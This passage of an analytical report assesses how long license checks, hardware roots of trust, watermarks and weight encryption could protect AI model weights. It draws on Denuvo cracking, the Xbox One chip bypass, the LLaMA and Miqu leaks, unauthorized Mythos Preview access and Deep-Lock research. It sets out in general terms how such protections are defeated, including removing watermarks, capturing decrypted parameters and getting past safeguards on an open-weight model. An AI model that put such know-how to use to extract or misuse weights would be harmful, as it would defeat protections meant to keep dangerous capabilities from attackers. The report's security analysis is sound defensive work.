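Denuvo then sued the cracker voices38 in September. It owns none of the games involved, so it sued under the US ban on circumventing digital locks. According to Van der Sar, this appears to be the first time Denuvo has sued a cracker in a US court. The bypass group DenuvOwO closed soon afterwards. Tagliaferri, in *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, saw the closure as a possible win for Irdeto but added that the cracks were continuing.

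Finding voices38 has been harder. The court let Denuvo demand records from the chat service Discord, the discussion site Reddit and Valve, which runs the game store Steam. Van der Sar describes the results in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord had no email address, phone number or internet address on file, and Reddit refused to produce anything. Valve supplied records for seven accounts. The billing names differed, and the billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. In late November Denuvo asked the court for 90 more days, a few days after voices38 had posted another crack, for *Phantom Blade Zero*, from a new Reddit account with the name spelled with a zero.

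This person advertises dozens of cracks in public and buys many of the games through a store that takes payment details. Someone who broke the protection on an AI model and told nobody would leave the owner far less evidence for tracing them.

### What a few weeks are worth

The best evidence on what publishers gain from Denuvo is William Volckmann's study *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published online in *Entertainment Computing* in 2024. Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

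Volckmann used the variation in when cracks appeared to estimate their effect on sales, because simply comparing cracked and uncracked games would be misleading if crackers preferred popular ones. Some games were cracked in the first week, some after months and some not at all, and he argued that this timing was close to random. He tested the assumption by checking whether a game's features predicted how soon it was cracked. According to heise online's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long*, price and ratings did not. If the timing is random, the earnings of games not yet cracked can be used to estimate what the cracked ones would have earned without a crack.

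Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated revenue indirectly. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* explains that he used the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players.

He found that earlier cracks reduce revenue more. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) estimates that a game cracked in its release week earns about 20% less in total than it would have uncracked, while a crack after six weeks costs about 5% and one after twelve weeks costs almost nothing. For a game that would earn $50 million uncracked, the estimates work out as follows.

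| When the crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Loss | Revenue left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release week | About 20% | $10 million | $40 million |
| After six weeks | About 5% | $2.5 million | $47.5 million |
| After twelve weeks | Near zero | Near zero | About $50 million |

The first six weeks of delay save the publisher $7.5 million, or $1.25 million a week. The next six weeks save $2.5 million, or about $420,000 a week. Another year of protection after that saves almost nothing.

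A later crack does less damage because it can divert only sales that have not happened yet. As a rough model, the loss equals the share of buyers the crack diverts multiplied by the fraction of revenue still to come. If a crack on release day costs 20% of all revenue, it diverts 20% of buyers. If that share stays the same, a 5% loss from a crack at six weeks means that a quarter of the revenue was still to come, because 20% of 25% is 5%. By twelve weeks, hardly any revenue is still to come.

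A publisher can use these figures to decide whether Denuvo is worth buying. Suppose it expects a 50% chance of a crack in the release week and a 50% chance that the protection lasts at least twelve weeks. Its expected loss on the $50 million game is then $5 million. Without protection, pirates would have the game on the first day and the loss might be $10 million. Denuvo would then save the publisher up to $5 million. Even with a 50% chance of an early crack, it could be worth buying if its fees and the sales lost to customers who refuse to buy protected games total less than that.

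That calculation goes beyond the study, because all 86 games had Denuvo. Volckmann compared cracked games with uncracked ones, not with games sold without protection. A game with no DRM might lose less than 20%, perhaps because it runs better or because some players buy it to show they approve of the lack of DRM. His study therefore can't show that buying Denuvo raises a publisher's profit.

Another weakness of the estimates is that reviews and player counts follow sales only roughly. The claim that cracks arrive at random is plausible when two people choose their targets by taste, but an unmeasured factor, such as players' excitement before the release, could affect both sales and the crackers' interest. Volckmann excludes games that people buy mainly because their friends play them from his conclusion, since a pirated copy often cannot join online matches. News reports also differ on the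 average loss. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives 19%, while heise online gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20%. These problems do not change the main pattern, in which early cracks cost much more than late ones because most big games earn the bulk of their money soon after release.

The data end in 2022, three years before the bypasses. If pirates can now play nearly every game within hours, most releases belong in the table's top row, and Denuvo saves publishers far less than it used to. But the loss may be below 20%, because a bypass that makes people turn off their PC's defenses is a worse substitute for buying the game than an ordinary crack is.

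Some publishers already treat Denuvo as temporary. Capcom removed it from *Monster Hunter World* and *Resident Evil Village* some time after release. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Denuvo's contracts include monthly or per-activation charges, which would give publishers another reason to drop it once the early sales are over. Volckmann saw ["little justification"](S14) for keeping it longer than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*.

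### When delay would be enough for a dangerous model

A game publisher can accept a crack in the thirteenth week because the harm from piracy is spread over many lost sales, and by then most sales have already been made. If the protected product is instead a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, one successful use in week thirteen could do as much damage as one on the day of release.

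Delay succeeds here only if the danger shrinks while the protection holds, and the most natural way is for other people to use the time to build defenses. This is promising for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. If its owner gives software companies early access, they can find and repair many of the flaws before attackers get the model, so an attacker who later breaks the check will find less to exploit. Defenses against a new disease take longer because laboratories have to test vaccines and factories have to produce them.

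To remove the whole risk, the delay has to last as long as the work on defenses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a capable model in the wrong hands carries the same small risk of catastrophe every month until defenses are ready, and that a license check delays unauthorized use by three months. If the defenses take three months, the check removes all of the risk. If they take a year, it removes 25%. If they take five years, it removes only 5%, even though the same delay would prevent nearly all of a game publisher's loss.

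Delay can also lose its value because other developers release equally capable models that anyone can download. An attacker then gains nothing by breaking the check, but the check can't reduce the danger that remains. How long delay stays valuable depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of the freely available ones.

The owner would also need to be able to rely on the delay, and Denuvo's record suggests that its length is hard to predict. The same product held for months in 2016, for hours in 2017 and for years on some games after 2020, and Volckmann found that neither price nor ratings predicted which games would be cracked first. A publisher with thirty games can tolerate this because good results on some make up for bad results on others. A developer with one leading model has no other results to offset a bad one, and a government planning its defenses around twelve weeks of protection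 might get two days.

Finally, the owner has to know when the delay has ended. Game crackers compete for credit, so a publisher learns about a crack almost at once and can drop the protection, change its prices or start a lawsuit. If a state secretly broke the check on a model, the developer might still be telling software companies they had eight weeks left to fix their products a month after the attackers had started running the model.

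## The Xbox One, a hardware check that held for twelve years

The Windows and Denuvo checks depend on software running on a machine that its owner controls. Microsoft built the Xbox One's check into the game console's chip, which runs only programs that Microsoft has signed. The console went on sale in November 2013, and millions of people had one at home that they could open and experiment on. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls the first public, reproducible bypass of the console's security.

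### How each program checks the next

When someone switches on an Xbox One, a small security processor starts before the main processor on the same chip. It runs a program that the factory built permanently into the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives the program's size as about 19 kilobytes. The program reads the next piece of startup software from the console's storage, decrypts it and verifies Microsoft's digital signature. If the signature is valid, that software runs and does the same for the next piece, and so on up to the operating system and the game. If someone has changed even one byte of this software, the signature no longer matches and the console stops.

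The hospital in the earlier example could edit the instruction that decides whether the weights load. An Xbox owner gains nothing from a similar edit, because an earlier program has already verified the program that contains the instruction. Only the fixed code that runs first has no earlier program to verify it. That code and the secret keys in the chip are the console's root of trust.

The same chain keeps secrets inside the processor. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a security firm's conference notes, each key is available only during the startup stage that needs it. The processor decrypts a game, then re-encrypts it with a different key before placing it in the console's memory chips, so someone who taps the wires to those chips reads only encrypted data. The security processor also stops the owner from returning to an older version of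 the system software with known flaws. The keys change between versions too. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of Gaasedelen's talk, explains that an attacker who breaks one version still can't decrypt or run later updates and games.

### An attack should cost more than ten games

Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the console's security with the chipmaker AMD, publicly presented the design in 2019. His team treated the console's owner as the attacker, whereas PC security protects the owner from outsiders. As 3mdeb explains, companies sell modern consoles for less than they cost to make and earn the money back on games, so widespread piracy can threaten the whole business.

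The team trusted only the processor. An owner could replace or imitate the hard disk, disc drive and memory, and attach equipment to any of the processor's pins. Changing the processor's 28-nanometer circuits would cost more than it was worth.

Microsoft wanted an attack on the Xbox One to cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to be impossible. According to 3mdeb's notes, someone with a chip manufacturer's analysis tools could get through almost any protection. Microsoft assumed that no owner would spend thousands of dollars on such tools to save a few hundred.

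That rule works for a console because the savings are small and easy to estimate. But if stealing GPT-4 saved a thief the $78 million it reportedly cost to train, an attack would have to cost 130,000 times Microsoft's target before it stopped being worthwhile. A group that wants a model in order to do harm isn't trying to save money, so the rule can't be used to work out how much protection is enough.

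### The Xbox 360 and its disc drive

Microsoft's earlier consoles did much worse. The first Xbox, from 2001, relied heavily on a secret 512-byte startup program in one of its chips. RET2's *JTAG Hacking the Original Xbox 2023* (2023) recounts that someone extracted it less than three months after the launch.

The Xbox 360, released in 2005, had a far stronger core. icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2* describes its hypervisor, the program that controls all the other software on the console, as one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has ever written. The security engineer who wrote the article knew of only one software bug in the hypervisor before he found another.

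Pirates had little need to attack the hypervisor, because they could change the disc drive's software so that the console accepted copied discs. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Meets Xbox Hacker* quotes the console hacker Felix Domke on an early flaw that let owners run their own programs, including the Linux operating system. Domke said few people had tried to use the flaw for piracy, because an easier method already existed. Other hackers later found a way to interfere with the processor during startup.

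The Xbox 360 has also become easier to attack. Rob (2026) reported in *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* that a developer known as Grimdoomer released a lasting modification in October 2026 that needs only software. The Xbox One's designers had removed the openings that the earlier hardware attack used, according to TechSpot, and they no longer trusted the disc drive.

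### Two years of work on the 2013 model

Gaasedelen presented his attack at RE//verse, a reverse-engineering conference in Orlando. It interferes electrically with the chip while the fixed startup code is running. Because every later check depends on that code, the attack gave him control of all the software above it. According to a news report quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026), he could run unsigned programs at every level and decrypt the console's games and system software.

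He began in early 2024 and had never carried out this kind of attack before, according to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog post that retells the talk. He was already known for his work on the first Xbox's security. Semiconductor Engineering reports that he built custom equipment and restarted consoles automatically between 100,000 and several million times. He also used AI extensively to write programs that imitated parts of the console, so he could test attacks without a large collection of hardware.

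Two years of work by one person is at most 24 person-months. A team in RAND's OC3 class has ten experienced professionals, who could put in that much time in under three months. An OC4 operation has 1,200 person-months, fifty times as much. Adding people doesn't always speed up work proportionally, but much of this work consisted of restarting consoles, and a larger team can run many consoles at once. A criminal group or a company could therefore probably have achieved the same break years earlier, if it had recruited someone with the right skills.

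Repeating the attack is much easier than discovering it. The CyberSec Guru says the attack now takes a few inexpensive parts and basic soldering, and succeeds within half an hour. But it still requires several changes to the console's hardware, and Pure Xbox doubts that an ordinary owner would want to try. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will build a small add-on chip to automate it.

The attack works only on the original 2013 model. According to The CyberSec Guru, Microsoft had switched on detectors for this kind of interference by the end of 2014, so it seems to have expected something like this attack. *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation by Weston (2018), lists protection against physical attacks as a feature of the later Xbox One X. Gaasedelen suspects that the detectors could also be attacked but has no plans to try.

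Microsoft can't repair the consoles it has already sold. An update can replace every program that the fixed code verifies, but not the fixed code itself, which is part of the chip's circuitry. Microsoft had a good reason to make this code unchangeable. If an update could rewrite it, an attacker might find a way to do the same, and no program runs earlier that could detect the change. Chen had called a bug in this code the one software mistake from which Microsoft could not recover. Gaasedelen didn't need a bug, because his interference made the chip itself malfunction.

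So the only full repair is a new chip, which fixes new machines but not those already sold. If an AI model supplier relied on a chip with this kind of flaw, it would have to either stop trusting every chip of that type, including those of honest customers, or accept that an attacker could seek out an old one.

### Strength or lack of interest?

The games themselves stayed secret for ten years and eight months, rather than the full twelve years. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records that in July 2024, 20 months before Gaasedelen's talk, hackers released tools that used software flaws to copy readable games out of ordinary consoles. Microsoft fixed the flaws, and the group found another method that worked on two of the newer versions.

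A related exploit released that month gave users control only of the area where apps run and did not make piracy possible on the console. Wccftech's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* notes that Microsoft opens the same area to anyone in developer mode. One of the exploit's developers later wrote on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, that neither he nor his colleague had expected readable game data to be accessible from there.

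Developer mode is also one reason to doubt that strong security alone kept the console from being broken. Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* explains that the owner of any retail Xbox One can switch it into a mode that runs their own software but no retail games. Switching once cost $20, according to Input's *Microsoft almost killed one of Xbox's best features*, and people used the mode to play games written for much older consoles. A commenter on Hacker News recalled a Microsoft developer calling this a deliberate way to separate hobbyists from pirates. On the Xbox 360, someone who only wanted to run Linux had to break the console's security, and pirates could then use what he had learned. Developer mode let hobbyists run their own software on the Xbox One without breaking its security.

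Most Xbox One games were also available on PC, often in better quality, according to 3DTested's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*. A pirate who wanted *FIFA 18* in 2017 could download a cracked PC version on release day, and so had no reason to spend two years hacking a console.

Online bans also made modified consoles less useful. Microsoft can exclude a console from its online services, and one commenter on Hacker News complained that a banned console can't use developer mode either. It is hard to say how many people this deterred. A ban matters to someone who plays with friends online, but a person running a stolen AI model needs no service from its developer and would lose nothing from being banned.

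Rival consoles offer a rough test of these explanations. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, claimed that both the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without a crack that allowed piracy. This overstated the PlayStation 4's record, since hackers had already broken some versions of its system software. A jailbreak is a modification that lets a console run unapproved software. In September 2026, an easily available one gave people free access to full game libraries on practically any PlayStation 5, the PlayStation 4's successor, according to Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*. In October, a researcher demonstrated the first software jailbreak of the Nintendo Switch 2, which had been on sale for 16 months, as Z0RN (2026) reported in *Nintendo Switch 2*.

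Many PlayStation games also come out on PC, and hackers broke those consoles anyway, which suggests that the Xbox One held out partly because of its design. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Sony and Nintendo have more exclusive games. The PlayStation 5 jailbreak worked with one of the newest, *Marvel's Wolverine*, according to Parker (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak May Have Just Opened The Floodgates To Piracy*. Sony and Nintendo also don't offer ordinary owners anything like developer mode.

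The amount of work Gaasedelen put in is better evidence of the console's strength than the date he finished. A check that takes one expert two years of full-time work to break will last twelve years if attackers' combined effort averages only a sixth of one full-time expert. The true figure for the Xbox One is unknown, because people who fail rarely publish, and earlier attackers did not have his AI tools. The console's record does not show that a similar chip would protect a leading AI model for twelve years, since the model would attract far more experts.

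The ten-game rule also doesn't account for Gaasedelen's motives. KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked* reports that he wanted the challenge and hoped to help people repair and preserve old consoles. He no longer plays video games, and pirated games alone would not have justified the effort.

AI tools may bring in more people like him, as well as people with far less skill. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes amateurs using AI to take apart games and get around console restrictions.

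### One modified console or one copied file

Gaasedelen's attack modifies a single console. Each additional user needs another 2013 model and has to repeat the same physical work on it. This is why hardware that has to be broken one unit at a time can hold back mass piracy so well.

A game copied out of the console is a file, so the millionth copy is as easy to make as the second. But an unmodified Xbox One will not run the copy, so the person who receives it needs a modified console or a PC program that imitates one. Microsoft's check therefore protects a game both by keeping the file secret and by controlling which machines can use it.

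Model weights lose both protections as soon as someone copies them, decrypted, out of a protected chip.

| What the attacker obtains | What the next user needs |
| --- | --- |
| A modified console | Another console of the same model, and the same physical work |
| A decrypted console game | A modified console, or a program that imitates one |
| Decrypted model weights | Suitable hardware and ordinary inference software |

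A supplier of protected models therefore has to worry about its least trustworthy customer rather than its average one. Suppose 500 customers each hold an encrypted copy, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of extracting the weights or losing the copy to someone who does. If these chances are independent, the weights have about a 39% chance of getting out within a year. Encrypting each customer's copy with a different key would not change this, because the decrypted weights would be the same.

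## The LLaMA and Mistral leaks, and what a check could have done

In the two best-known leaks of model weights, those of LLaMA and Mistral models, the developers had given readable files to selected outsiders, and the files soon spread publicly. Nobody had to break any protection, so the leaks do not test how strong a license check can be, but they help indicate which kinds of check would still matter after a recipient passes on a copy.

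### LLaMA on a public torrent

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023), researchers, government officials and members of civil society could ask for the weights through an online form. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted two versions of the model as a torrent. Torrent users download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. The larger version had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive.

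Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to the application form, supposedly to save bandwidth. A second proposal linked to another set of weights.

Nellis reported in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims* that Meta promised a few days later to keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers. Meta conceded only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Its statement defended the release policy but could not take the leaked files out of circulation, and takedown requests do little more against a torrent. A website that receives one can remove its copy or link, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights still has them and can share them again.

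LLaMA's weights are still easy to find. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists LLaMA among the models whose weights anyone can download and links to a copy of the 65-billion-parameter version. That copy is in a different account from Meta's later models. Meta soon stopped choosing who could get the weights. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

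Meta screened people through an application form, but only once, before the download. It could in principle have encrypted the weights and released the key only to approved machines. That would have defeated much of the purpose of the release, because many researchers want to change a model or study its inner workings. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research requires the weights themselves. Researchers who can read all the weights can also copy them.

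### A customer's copy of a Mistral model

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, users spent the next few days guessing whose model it was. One theory was that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantization rounds a model's numbers so that they take up less space and the model can run on weaker computers. For example, reducing a model with 70 billion parameters from 16 bits per number to four shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35.

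Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mistral had retrained Llama 2 to have a model to offer its first customers, and had finished the main training in September 2023. The model was about four months old when it leaked. It still did at least as well as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model, in most of the tests users ran, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

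Mistral did not appear to want the files taken down. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". He could joke about the leak because Mistral had better models by then and was about to sell them, but the owner of a dangerous model could not treat a leak so lightly.

A modest check might have prevented this leak, because a protection that a skilled attacker could defeat in a month can still stop someone who acts on impulse. RAND's scale puts insiders in OC3, together with criminal groups, but this insider needed only a readable file and an account on a website. If Mistral had run the model on its own servers, or delivered encrypted weights and kept the key out of employees' reach, the leaker would probably have had no usable weights to post.

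### What a watermark can trace

A watermark here is a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. Mensch did not explain how Mistral's worked or whether it had led the company to the customer. In a simple made-up scheme, the seller secretly picks 10,000 of the model's numbers, then raises them all very slightly in one customer's copy and lowers them very slightly in another's. To read the mark, the seller subtracts the original numbers from those in the leaked file and averages the differences. Each set of 10,000 numbers records one yes-or-no digit. Nine digits give 512 combinations, enough to tell 500 customers apart, and change 90,000 of the model's 70 billion numbers.

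This mark could survive quantization, because rounding errors mostly cancel out when averaged. Suppose the typical rounding error is ten times as large as the seller's change. Averaging over 10,000 numbers divides the error by 100, the square root of 10,000. The seller's change is then ten times as large as the remaining error, so it is easy to see.

Deliberate removal is a harder test. A thief can train the model a little further or add random changes to its weights. Two customers who compare their copies can see exactly which weights differ.

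Even a perfect watermark would not make a leaked model less useful to anyone who downloads it. It can show whose model leaked and which customer held that copy, which gives each customer a reason to be careful. It can't identify the employee who leaked the file, or distinguish a customer who leaked it from one it was stolen from. It also works only if the owner sees the leaked copy, so it is useless against a thief who keeps the file private.

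### A leaker can leave the seller's software behind

If Mistral had supplied its model with inference software that contacted an activation server at every start, the employee could still have posted the weights without that software. Other programs could already run them. Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, a free program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, in March 2023. Some companies also run other developers' models as a business. For example, the software company Notion used the startup Fireworks AI to run open-weight models inside its product, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

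A seller might try to prevent this by storing the weights in an unusual format that only its own software can read. But that software has to contain the instructions for reading the format, so one skilled person can work them out and publish a converted file for everyone else. Changing a model's format is routine work. Within days of the Miqu leak, someone had published an unquantized version of it. (Researchers have also tried to make the numbers themselves useless without a key.)

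### Mythos Preview, where the weights stayed put

In April 2026 a group of outsiders used a far more capable model without authorization. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to about 40 companies so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat were using the model on the day of the announcement. The group used the access of one member, who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and guessed where the model was with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from another company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its vendors' systems.

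Although the headline uses the word "leaked", the report describes people using a model on somebody else's computers and does not suggest that they obtained the weights. That difference matters more than how they got in, because Anthropic could cancel the access, leaving the group with only the answers it had saved. Mistral had no such option once its weights had leaked.

But an access check might not have kept the group out. Such a check tests an account, a machine or a network, and one that trusted the vendor's access would have let the group in. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had legitimate access, and considered a leak almost inevitable. Anthropic could have tied each permission to a named person and a specific device. That would have made borrowed access harder to use, but it would also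 have burdened the defenders the program was meant to help.

The power to revoke access also does little good until the owner learns of the intrusion. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously since the announcement and still had access. Greig cites Google's security researchers, who saw criminals with stolen company accounts at AI providers run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and up to $1 million at some companies before anyone revoked the access.

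In AISI's tests, each attempt by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network cost about $85, so $100,000 would pay for almost 1,200 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The thieves in Google's cases mostly wanted money, and many resold their access, but a buyer could have wanted it for another purpose.

A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Closing an account stops further questions, but the developer keeps the answers it has collected and any model it has trained on them.

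What a check can do therefore depends mainly on what the unauthorized user already has.

| What the user has | What a check can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readable weights | Nothing, unless it controls something else the user needs, such as chips | LLaMA, Miqu |
| Encrypted weights without the key | Refuse to release the key, which keeps the file useless | A disk stolen from a customer whose key is stored elsewhere |
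| Access to a hosted model | Refuse or end the access, once the owner knows that it is unauthorized | Mythos Preview |

The middle row looks almost as good for the owner as the last, but once the weights are encrypted, the owner has to protect a key that is much smaller and easier to steal. Copying two terabytes of weights over a 100-megabit connection takes almost two days, and a security team might notice. A typical decryption key is 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper. If the key leaks, everyone who already has the encrypted file can decrypt it, and the case moves permanently to the top row.

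### Thefts confirmed since 2025

There appears to be no public confirmation that anyone stole a leading proprietary model's complete weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is a break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs or adapts models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had detected no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險* ("Beware of AI security risks").

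On November 9 Fireworks corrected this, confirming that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that the intruders had reached incomplete model weights. Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that was after money. In late October someone had also reached Fireworks' development machines through a break-in at one of its cloud providers. None of the three reports mentions any weights appearing in public, and an incomplete model may be of little use to a thief.

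The absence of a bigger confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The public knows of LLaMA and Miqu because people posted them, and a thief who doesn't post the stolen model may go unnoticed. Even Fireworks, which was investigating with an outside security firm, took 34 days from discovering the first break-in to confirm that it had affected models.

### How long a leaked model stays ahead

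A leak adds the most danger while the leaked model is ahead of every open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates proprietary models' lead over open-weight ones from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score.

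On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open-weight model followed.

A proprietary model that scored exactly 337 and was leaked on the day Fable 5.1 came out would have stayed ahead of every open-weight model for 64 days. One that scored slightly higher would still have been ahead on December 3, after 93 days. About three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for now of how long a leaked model would stay ahead, although Raschka's figures for other flagship open-weight models range from about two to six months.

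The lead is longer in cybersecurity. On October 16, 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity abilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, measure the gap back from October, but Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, so the gap at its release would have been more like four to five months.

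The remaining lead also depends on the model's age when it leaks. If the lag stays constant, the remaining lead is the lag minus the time since release, or the lag plus the time until release if the model is stolen before then. The table uses lags of 93 days for general ability and 200 days for cybersecurity.

| When the weights leak | Lead in general ability | Lead in cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
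| 60 days before release | 153 days | 260 days |
| On release day | 93 days | 200 days |
| 60 days after release | 33 days | 140 days |
| 120 days after release | None | 80 days |

Unreleased models are thus the most valuable to steal. Late discovery can also use up much of a model's lead. If the owner of a newly released model took 34 days to confirm a theft, as Fireworks did, more than a third of the 93-day lead would be over before the owner could warn anyone.

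By these figures, a license check that kept stolen weights encrypted for three months, about as long as a game publisher needs Denuvo to prevent cracking, would outlast the model's lead in general ability. But the owner of a dangerous model cares about one or two abilities, and an average over many tests can be badly wrong about those.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives an average lag of four months in May 2026, but about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from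 photographs.

The lag can differ even within cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched proprietary models from four months earlier on short tests of specific skills. On the simulated network attack, which takes many steps, it only matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Still, an attacker who wants a model to carry out a whole operation on its own would care more about the longer gap.

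Using an average also means assuming fairly steady progress, but dangerous abilities can arrive in jumps. AISI counted Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and warned that the lag it had measured could not predict when open-weight models would make the same jump. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on software flaws without human help. Epoch AI used it to turn Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

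Those four months were valuable. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the weights had leaked on announcement day, attackers would have had the model at the same time as defenders. By September, a leak would have mattered much less, because GLM-5.3 was available and its safeguards were weak. Simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

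Raschka also cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, a model stolen from inside a company could have a longer lead than comparisons of public releases show.

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI says its results support no conclusions about abilities other than cyber ones. In biology, a stolen model's lead over open-weight models could be short if the ability comes with general progress that every developer is making. But if the ability depends on rare laboratory data that no open-weight developer has, a stolen model could stay ahead for years, and a check that delayed its use by three months would prevent only a small part of the harm.

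## Models made to fail without a key

When a license check is part of the inference software, someone can leak the weights without it. Since about 2020, several research groups have tried to build a lock into the weights instead, so that a copied file gives useless answers to anyone without a key. They tested most of these locks on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories and are thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

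### Encrypting every parameter

In *Deep-Lock* (2020), Alam and Mukhopadhyay encrypted each parameter of a trained model with its own small key. A standard procedure generates these keys from one master key that the owner chooses. The scheme mixes each parameter's bits with its small key, then swaps the result for another value using a fixed table from the encryption standard AES. A device with the master key can reverse both steps.

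Alam and Mukhopadhyay assume that the attacker has every encrypted parameter, knows the architecture and has some data resembling the training data, but lacks the key. They suggest keeping the key in a Trusted Platform Module that the attacker can't read. They used Deep-Lock to lock three image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million parameters. The right key left accuracy unchanged, while 100 random wrong keys reduced it to the level of guessing. In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) later found that Deep-Lock doubled the file sizes of four other models and made them take between 1.5 and 4 times as long to answer.

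Alam and Mukhopadhyay also tested an attacker who retrains the locked models on 10% of the training data. Accuracy never rose above guessing. This is limited evidence of protection, because someone with 6,000 labeled pictures of handwritten digits could train a new network without the locked weights and recognize more than 90% of digits. The test does show that the encrypted weights give the attacker no advantage over starting from scratch. That would be enough to protect a leading model, since training one from scratch costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

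A locked model is most vulnerable during an authorized run. Alam and Mukhopadhyay criticize ordinary product keys because the software checks them once and then leaves the unlocked model in memory. Deep-Lock requires the key for every answer, which they say keeps the unlocked model out of memory. But the processor has to multiply by the real parameters, so it must decrypt each one at some point during every answer. A customer who can record the decrypted parameters has an unlocked model after one run and never needs the key again.

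### Training a model to need a signal

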